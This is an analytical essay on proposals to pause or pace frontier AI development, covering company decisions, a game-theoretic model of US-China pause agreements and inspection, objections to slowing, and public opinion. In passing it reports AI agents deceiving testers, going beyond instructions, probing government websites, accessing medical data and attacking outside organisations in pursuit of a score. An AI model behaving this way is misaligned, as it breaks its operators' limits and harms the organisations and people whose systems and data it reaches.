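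On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and tended to go beyond its instructions without checking back. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model had also become more persistent, and OpenAI had to balance that ability against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want an agent that keeps working when it meets an obstacle, but some obstacles are put there deliberately to stop it.

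OpenAI's September training pause had begun a few days earlier, after its agents did things on US government websites that nobody had asked them to do. Condon (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to need more such pauses. At a staff meeting earlier in September, Altman had raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

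Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thinks OpenAI was right to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra but that the decision should not be left to a private company. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and Jackson expects companies that are behind, such as Google and Meta, to be tempted to catch up by ignoring safety concerns. He also distrusts OpenAI because its agents had repeatedly attacked outside organisations, and it seemingly took weeks to tell Australian officials that some of the agents had accessed government medical data. He wants governments to assess models and decide which are safe enough to release.

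The decision did not slow OpenAI very much. OpenAI kept the underlying model to build on and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited several weeks longer for a new model and could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. On the day OpenAI shelved the newer version, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The case shows that a leading company can accept a short delay under competition, but it is weak evidence that one would accept a delay of a year.

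### Anthropic drops a promise

Anthropic had promised to stop if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 it removed that promise from its scaling policy. Amodei defends the change as keeping the company flexible and influential. Favaro and Clark worry that less cautious developers would catch up, which is another reason not to stop alone.

Nathan Calvin was not the only one to object to the change. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the dropped commitment. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so their reasons for objecting probably differed. The signatories also accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

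The disagreement is partly about how rivals respond. If they would have ignored a pause by Anthropic, keeping the promise would have meant dropping out, with the drawbacks Carlsmith describes. If they would have slowed down too, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, Anthropic gave up a way to make the whole industry safer. There is little evidence that rivals ever slowed down because of the promise, but they had little reason to rely on it, since Anthropic could cancel it at any time and eventually did.

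Anthropic's six-week delay in November shows that it will still slow down alone when it chooses to. But under the new policy, outsiders cannot tell in advance what would make it stop. A promise to stop if it lacked strong evidence of safety might have forced Anthropic to do so by October, when METR criticised the company's evidence.

### The American lead

A country that is ahead can also use its lead to slow down. The AI Futures Project judges that, between the United States and China, the leading country is 4 to 8 months ahead, and that if it stopped, its rival would need about 12 months to catch up. These estimates are judgements rather than measurements.

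In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses them in an extension of the model of safety research described earlier. The follower starts six months behind and advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, for example from published methods. This learning closes about 11% of the gap each month. The follower has less left to learn as the gap narrows, so catching up with a stationary leader takes 12 months instead of six.

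The leader therefore stays ahead because the follower's own research is weaker, which reflects its smaller supply of advanced chips. In Gan's model, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader, and its own research produces only as much as 1.7% of the leader's compute would. If China depends less on American ideas, it would catch up sooner. It would take 7.6 months if 41% of its initial progress came from the leader.

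In the model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip restrictions might, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving the flow of ideas, perhaps through better security at AI companies, lengthens it to 14.9 months. Gan does not estimate what either policy would cost or assess whether it is feasible.

In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe depends heavily on what happens after the first country finishes. The next table shows the results for two cases, one where that country somehow ends the danger from its rival and one where the rival's project continues to the end.

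| | First to finish ends the danger | Both projects run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | not given |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

In the first column, a pause by the leader alone reduces the risk almost as much as a mutual pause of the same length. But it uses up the whole lead, and after 12 months the follower would overtake. A mutual pause can continue, and its second year reduces the risk by another 20 percentage points. In the second column, pausing alone achieves little, because the rival goes on to build an equally powerful system with less safety research.

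These figures depend on the earlier assumption that full-speed development in one country carries a 75% risk, and on the earlier guess about how quickly safety research works. They also depend on a pausing country moving its compute from capability research to safety. Comparing the two columns is more informative than any single number, since the comparison suggests that a country should not pause alone unless it knows how it would deal with a rival that finishes later.

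A domestic rule can increase the global risk while a rival races. In the first column's scenario, allocating 5% of compute to capability research and 25% to safety reduces that risk from 80% to 41%. A ceiling on monthly risk instead raises it to 97%, and requiring companies to do research with older models raises it to 87%. Both of these rules make the leader's own development safer, but they slow the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous. The follower then catches up, with systems that are just as capable but less safe. This counts against two of the AI Futures Project's four options, at least if the United States adopts them alone.

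### Why an agreement may weaken with time

If both countries pause and keep their promise, the gap in capability stays the same. But both continue to install chips, so a country that started cheating later would have more compute to cheat with. In Gan's model, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated from the start, 8.6 months if it began after one year of the pause, and 5.7 months if it began after two. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader would have to discover the cheating and respond.

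Gan then asks when it is worthwhile for both countries to keep the agreement. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a race is worth 1, and successful cheating is worth 3.2. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both are back in the race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught is about 32%, because

0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

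So an agreement can hold even if a secret project would succeed about two-thirds of the time. Those odds might satisfy an economist, but a defence minister would probably want far better ones.

As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep the chance of detection at 32%. After two years they would have to find a secret project about twice as fast as at the start, and in Gan's example that costs more than either country gains from cooperating. The agreement remains worthwhile for 18.9 months. If inspections cost half as much, it lasts 31.8 months, and if they cost twice as much, it can't start. A two-month delay in restarting a programme shortens it to 10.9 months. If both countries commit to doing the same amount of safety research, it lasts 25.5 months, because cooperation is then safer and cheating less tempting.

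Gan chose the values of cooperation, racing and cheating, and the cost of inspections, for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader, even temporarily, is a decisive gain. It gives the leader a fixed 12 months in which it could gain by cheating. If that period also shrinks, the agreement may last only 12.4 months. Two countries closer in compute have even less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for an agreement to start at the assumed cost of inspections.

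A more serious problem is that the game assumes a 40% risk from a race, while the rest of the model uses 80%. At 80%, the leader would rather let a rival that cheats get ahead than restart a race that would probably kill everyone. Its threat to restart the race is therefore not credible until about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. If the game used the same risks as the rest of the model, the agreement would work only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

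The AI Futures Project has proposed a much longer agreement, under which the United States and China would pause in 2035 and resume in 2040. The time limit in Gan's model would expire long before 2040, but only because both countries keep adding compute for research, which shortens the catch-up time. If the agreement also froze their stock of chips, as stricter treaty proposals might, the catch-up time in the model would stop falling, though better methods could still shorten it.

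### What inspectors could see

A large AI project needs physical things that are difficult to hide. Advanced chips come from a specialised supply chain, so governments could record who buys them and inspectors could count them. Data centres are big buildings with heavy cooling equipment, and they use so much electricity that an unexplained load can attract attention. Foreign governments could use satellites to watch for construction. A project also needs skilled staff, who may leave other jobs suddenly, stop publishing or talk to a journalist.

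Inspectors cannot tell what a data centre is doing just by seeing it, because similar chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model. They would need records of how the chips were used and a way to check those records. The proposal for a pause in 2035 would therefore allow training only in audited data centres and make AI research transparent.

Better training methods would be the hardest kind of progress to detect. A researcher can find one with a small experiment and keep the result in a notebook or in her head. The new method may let a hidden data centre do what once took a much larger one. Inspectors who found no new chips could correctly report full compliance while a secret project caught up.

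Inspections may also be dangerous for a country. Gan cites work by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a country's weaknesses. A data centre, for example, might run military systems as well as hold a developer's secrets. Gan's calculation includes the resources that inspections require but leaves out this loss of security, which could easily matter more to a defence ministry.

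Detecting a violation is useful only if there is time to respond. A 1989 American assessment of nuclear verification distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a violation matters, and taking countermeasures in time. In Gan's model, a country that detected cheating ten months after it began would be in time if the cheating began at the start of a pause, but too late if it began a year into the pause.

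### Where governments stood in December 2026

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot" and meant to stay ahead. Condon reports that Trump considers fears about AI overblown. His position is close to that of the player who denies the risk in the game above, and it gives China reason to expect the United States to keep going whatever China does.

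His administration does sometimes intervene for security reasons. In June it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and to let the government approve access customer by customer (Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). That delayed customers' access but did not limit how fast OpenAI could build the next model. In September Trump also agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. Sharing information is far less than a pause, but governments that did not even share information would find it very hard to arrange inspections.

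China has published stronger warnings about losing control of AI. In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

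None of this commits China to slowing down. A mutual pause would preserve the American lead, so Beijing has reason to suspect that proposals to slow down are meant to keep China in second place. Chinese leaders may refuse a pause for that reason even if they accept the danger. The United States could make an agreement more attractive by sharing safety research or the benefits of AI, but sharing anything useful might also narrow its lead.

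OpenAI says it will campaign for internationally compatible ways of deciding when development should slow or stop, even if that slows the growth of model capabilities. In a speech on 23 November, reported by Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He can't impose one, and any framework that restrained the most advanced AI development would need the agreement of the United States and China.

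A smaller group had already signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web, the group included six countries, among them France and Canada, and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

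## The case against deliberate slowing

Many people would oppose a slowdown even if the United States and China both agreed to one. Some think the danger is small or speculative, and some think nobody can steer technology for long. Others take the danger seriously but expect a slowdown to make it worse. New evidence can affect these people differently. A serious incident might persuade someone who had thought AI harmless to support strict limits, but it would make someone who feared panicky lawmaking more worried about such laws.

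### Doubts about the danger

The investor Marc Andreessen is probably the best-known opponent of restrictions. *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (Gordon, 2023) covers his 7,000-word essay attacking "doomers", people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Andreessen argued in it that AI is not alive and has no goals of its own, so it has no reason to kill anyone. However, OpenAI's agents attacked another company while pursuing a high score, even though they were not alive.

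Marc Andreessen's 2026 interviews give a better reason for doubt. In a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), his firm's repost of a Latent Space podcast episode, he says the world is messy and contains 8 billion people, so it will change more slowly than either utopians or doomers expect. In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he discusses what he sees as the biggest barriers to progress, many of which are regulations and institutions rather than technology.

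If he is right about institutions, slowing frontier AI development would do less harm than he suggests, because hospitals and schools would still have plenty of existing AI to adopt. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread only as fast as people and organisations can adapt. Their view fits the evidence from medicine, where experiments and trials hold back new treatments, but it fits AI research much less well, because an AI company can use a new model on its own code the same day.

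segyges, in *Against Doom and Pause AI*, collects sceptical essays and complains that people who expect doom have not changed their opinions as AI has changed. The complaint is unfair to some of them. Zvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, opposed an immediate halt in August 2026 but said he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier, although the change was towards more alarm.

He thinks sincere disagreements about AI policy usually stem from different expectations of how fast AI will improve. Dean Ball, who signed the employees' statement, wrote that he wanted only a temporary slowdown, to a pace still much faster than today's. Samuel Hammond, who also writes on AI policy, expects fully automated research to produce in a day what recently took three to six months. That would be a speed-up of roughly 90 to 180 times, whereas METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was about two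 times. People who expect the speed-up to stop near two times can reasonably oppose limits they would support if they shared Hammond's forecast.

### Whether anyone can steer technology

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which reaches the bottom despite any barriers people put in its way.

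Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that different people often make the same invention independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, they had irrigation, currency and professional armies, much like the Spanish. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that enough compute to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained it.

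The founders expect advanced AI to be as hard to give up as nuclear weapons. Nothing could replace those weapons, so many countries built them despite efforts to prevent it. Countries have restricted nuclear power and human cloning, but the founders argue that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal and gas could replace it, and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

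But only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so the effort to limit them has had some success. The founders also accept that people can delay a technology, which is all that pacing is meant to do. Their argument about inevitability therefore works only against permanent bans. They argue against pacing separately, claiming that automating every job would bring such great benefits, including medical cures, that people should want it sooner.

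Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, regard prominent debates about the future of AI as largely subjective disagreements about the history and future of technology. This seems true of the comparison with a stream, but how long a limit on chips would hold is a more practical question. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies to Mechanize that people can influence which technologies come first. For instance, a government could pay for better ways to monitor AI before companies automate their research. Like Mechanize, Keller believes in *Water Above the Ocean* that technology largely determines how societies develop, but he worries about this because governments that no longer need their citizens' work may not treat them well.

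Opponents of slowing disagree about whether AI will replace people. In *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), Andreessen says he believes AI will expand what people can do rather than replace them. Mechanize's founders expect AI to replace nearly all human workers and say people should be glad about it.

A few people would accept losing the world we know in exchange for progress. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a 2026 post, takes this position. It compares pausing AI to pausing electricity in 1880, because AI may soon drive most economic growth. It also argues that humanity is not the whole world, just as the hunter-gatherer tribes that farmers wiped out were not. The writer still predicts that people and AI will live together peacefully.

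One commenter replied that even if AI stopped getting smarter in 2027, robots and other uses of it would push economic growth above 5% a year. The writer doubted this. The moral argument favours haste only if the AIs that replaced people would have good lives. The economist Philip Trammell, whom Zvi quotes, warns that self-replicating machines might compete until they had burned up all the available energy, which nobody would want. Someone who cares about AIs as much as people therefore still has a reason to be careful.

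### Overhang

People who accept the danger have other reasons to oppose a slowdown, one of which is overhang. During a halt, companies may keep buying chips and researchers may keep finding better methods. Suppose a company's compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, and the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, an estimate that Carlsmith cites. After a two-year halt, the company would have 16 times as much compute and could use it 8 times as efficiently, so its next model could be trained with the equivalent of 128 times as much compute as its last.

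The overhang does harm because the company skips the models in between, not because the powerful model arrives any earlier. Without the halt, the company would have reached the same point in the same two years. Researchers learned a lot from OpenAI's agents because the agents were capable enough to cause trouble but too weak to do lasting damage. If companies skipped the next such stage, people would miss the lessons from it and have less time to improve their defences.

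The real overhang would probably be smaller. Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, partly because researchers would have less compute for experiments. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they could not use them for training. A government can limit the effect of the remaining overhang by ending the halt in steps. If it let the largest training runs double every three months, companies would need 21 months to use up a 128-fold overhang, though they would press the government to go faster because idle chips are expensive. Overhang is therefore a strong objection to a halt that ends all at once on a fixed date, like the one proposed in 2023, but a weaker objection to gradual limits.

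### Power for whoever runs the restrictions

A regulator that can stop companies from training AI has a lot of power, but it does not need AI of its own. Carlsmith compares such a regulator to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft without building them and leaves several manufacturers free to compete.

No neutral body has that role between countries. Carlsmith worries that countries might merge their AI work into a single project, or that one country might use military supremacy to enforce the rules on everyone else. The same people could then control the strongest AI and have the power to forbid rivals.

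Policing research is also dangerous. Work on better training methods is so hard to detect that governments would need surveillance Carlsmith calls "extremely scary" to be confident that nobody anywhere was doing it.

Fast development can also concentrate power in companies whose private models are far ahead of everyone else's. Fist and Khan cite the United Fruit Company, which successfully lobbied for a military coup in Guatemala, as an example of what a powerful company can do. A fair comparison therefore has to include the power that companies would gain without restrictions.

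Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, making them transparent and setting expiry dates for restrictions. These protections could work well for a national regulator, which courts and voters can overrule. They would be much less reliable for a global authority with overwhelming military force, since nobody could make it give up its powers when they expired. The danger of concentrated power is therefore a serious objection to a worldwide ban on research, but a weak one to audits of a few American companies.

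### A cartel of leading companies

Andreessen's 2023 essay compares AI regulation to Prohibition, which Baptists supported on principle while bootleggers profited from it. He argues that people who sincerely fear AI help chief executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and from open models, whose published weights anyone can run or change.

Regulation could favor large companies over smaller rivals without any conspiracy. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, but half for one with $100 million. Coordination among the leading companies is another risk. Hammond proposes an industry group with narrow exemptions from competition law, which would set standards, pay for independent evaluations and enforce coordinated delays. Its members would be tempted to choose standards that their smaller rivals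 could not meet.

But a cartel normally makes money by selling less at a higher price. Several pacing plans would instead make companies move compute from research to serving customers, which should make existing models cheaper. A limit on the most capable models would also give smaller companies time to catch up. So whether pacing protects the leading companies depends on the rule. Requiring every developer to buy an expensive licence would help them, while a capability limit that exempts small developers would probably hurt them.

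Open models are harder to regulate, because a regulator can order a company to switch off a dangerous model on its own servers but cannot recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded. If regulators must be able to withdraw any model above a certain capability, companies cannot publish the weights of such models. Even if this limit made people safer, it would hurt start-ups, which would have to rent strong models from larger competitors, and outside researchers, who would need permission to study them.

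### Development in less careful hands

One fear is that secret projects would overtake companies that obey the rules, a smaller-scale version of the fear that China would overtake a slower United States. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* recounts a conversation between a supporter of a pause and antra, a contributor to the group Anima Labs. The supporter came away more wary of pausing.

According to antra, few outsiders try to find better ways to build AI, because they expect the frontier companies to get there first. A pause would remove that competition and make secret research more rewarding. The owner of a secret AI could also profit from it every day, whereas a secret nuclear weapon can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it. For these reasons, antra doubts that a ban on training new AI could last more than three or four years before someone broke it.

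Three or four years would still be longer than the one or two Amodei hopes to gain, so antra's estimate, if right, is a problem mainly for plans that need decades.

antra also thinks politicians would find it nearly impossible to end a pause. Careful companies might then keep obeying it after secret projects had broken it. A pause that ended automatically unless governments renewed it would reduce this danger, though governments might keep renewing it out of habit.

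### Backlash and bad rules

If a slowdown prevents a catastrophe, many people will conclude there was never any danger. Programmers spent years fixing the millennium bug, and when little went wrong on 1 January 2000, some people decided the warnings had been a hoax. A slowdown that seemed unnecessary could likewise make voters reject a later one that they needed more.

This argument was stronger in 2023, when a halt would have produced few results. Researchers now have models worth studying, and during a slowdown they could publish the faults they found. A voter who read that researchers had caught a model deceiving its testers would have less reason to think the delay pointless. Nobody knows whether such findings would be enough to convince voters, because no government has tried this.

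Public fear could also lead to excessive regulation. Barnett argued in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* in 2024 that societies usually regulate technology too much, so people who campaign for more rules on AI will probably push regulation past the best level. But Carlsmith points out that AI companies have to prove far less about safety than airlines or nuclear plants do. Both may be right if governments regulate too little before a disaster and too much after it.

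antra's optimistic estimate is a 50% chance that regulation passed after an incident would be good, and antra asks who would take that bet. Whether it is worth taking depends on how much harm bad rules would do. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% without regulation and good rules would lower it to 10%. If bad rules would raise it to 25%, the average risk with regulation is 17.5%, so the bet is worth taking. If bad rules would raise it to 35%, the average is 22.5%, which is worse than having no regulation.

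The pause supporter's answer was to write good rules before the next incident. Fist and Khan similarly fear that, without preparation, frightened politicians will choose crude measures such as the proposed ban on AI data centres. The ban would slow AI research, but it would also prevent people from using new compute to solve other problems.

### Preparing to regulate later

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, think AI's benefits will probably outweigh its risks if governments act sensibly. They doubt that markets can deal with threats to national security, or that strict precaution can identify what to regulate when the risks are uncertain. They would rather governments spend money now on the ability to regulate well later, by collecting information from AI companies, protecting whistleblowers, learning to test models and writing legal definitions that officials could quickly update.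 They expect these measures to cost taxpayers money but hardly burden the companies.

They would accept stronger rules "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed", which leaves open how clear the evidence must be. Winter and Bullock warn that governments that start preparing only once the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late. A well-prepared government could also be too late if it waited for unmistakable evidence before slowing development, especially if dangerous models can hide their capabilities.

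A report from the Institute for Progress examines three claims behind the employees' statement: that companies are close to automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that being able to slow it down is a good response. The institute finds real evidence for the first claim but mostly qualitative arguments for the other two. It also notes that, as of August 2026, tests by Epoch AI had shown no recent speed-up in AI capabilities. METR's later assessment of Anthropic makes a speed-up seem more likely, though it covers only one company.

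The institute would slow particular kinds of automated research if they crossed thresholds that careful analysis had linked to severe risks. The government would then encourage companies to move staff and compute to new applications, safety research or defences against misuse. Even then, AI might improve much faster than it does today. The institute hopes that people who disagree about the future can still agree to have thresholds, since someone who expects automated research to stay harmless has little to lose from a rule they expect never to apply. But they might well disagree about where to set the thresholds, which the institute leaves for later analysis.

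Meanwhile it recommends 23 measures that it thinks would be worthwhile even if the danger turned out to be small. They include:

- at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body;
- public reporting on how far companies have automated their research;
- a data centre built so that outsiders can fully verify how its owner uses it;
- better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases;
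- tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment.

The institute chose measures that should avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, putting careful companies at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that politicians could easily misuse. This answers several of the objections above, because a government can build the data centre without stopping anyone's research. The export controls fit less well because they are meant to extend the American lead. A reader of Fist and Khan's summary asked how that was compatible with moving resources away from frontier research. A country can gain a lead without speeding up, by holding its rival back, but that may make the rival less willing to cooperate.

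### Who may decide the pace

All these plans give someone authority over a technology that affects everyone. If governments do nothing, a few companies hold that authority, and the public has not agreed to that either.

In an October 2026 poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), eight in ten want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found a similar share, 63%, in February, with 16% unsure.

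These answers do not show support for any particular limit. Ortutay and Sanders quote Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. Some pacing plans would shift compute from research to serving customers, which could help employers automate work sooner. Someone with his worry might therefore dislike such a plan.

Support can also fall quickly when people learn about a policy's downsides. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a poll in which 37% would support a new data centre in their area, but only 12% would if it raised energy prices by $50 a month. People who say AI is moving too fast might similarly change their minds if a slower pace meant waiting longer for a cancer treatment.

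Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A month later, Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Voters can replace members of Congress, so Congress still has a better claim than a company to set limits for Americans, though not for the rest of the world.

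The political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes consulting everyone about AI in three stages in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Noema, August 2026). Within months, AI chatbots that already reach about a billion people would ask users what they want from AI and what it should never do. Groups of people would then debate the results online. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could confirm, change or replace the earlier drafts.

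Parts of this plan have worked on a smaller scale. Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries for online discussions in 2022, and Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question almost 81,000 users in a week in 2025. Landemore admits that chatbot users may not represent humanity and that the models' own values could distort the summaries. The final document would have only moral force, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many of its signatories violate.

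A bigger problem is that the companies would run the first stage despite having a strong interest in the answers. Weinberg (2026) also warns that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern public deliberation that relies on AI.

Xiyue (2026) likes citizens' assemblies but asks, in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, which questions about AI suit them. An assembly could sensibly discuss how much risk people should accept in return for earlier cures, since that is a question of values. It would be less useful for deciding whether a particular model is dangerous.

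The assembly may also finish too late. Landemore expects the full process to take several years, and companies may automate their research before it ends. A slowdown could give the assembly time to finish, but somebody else would have to order the slowdown first.
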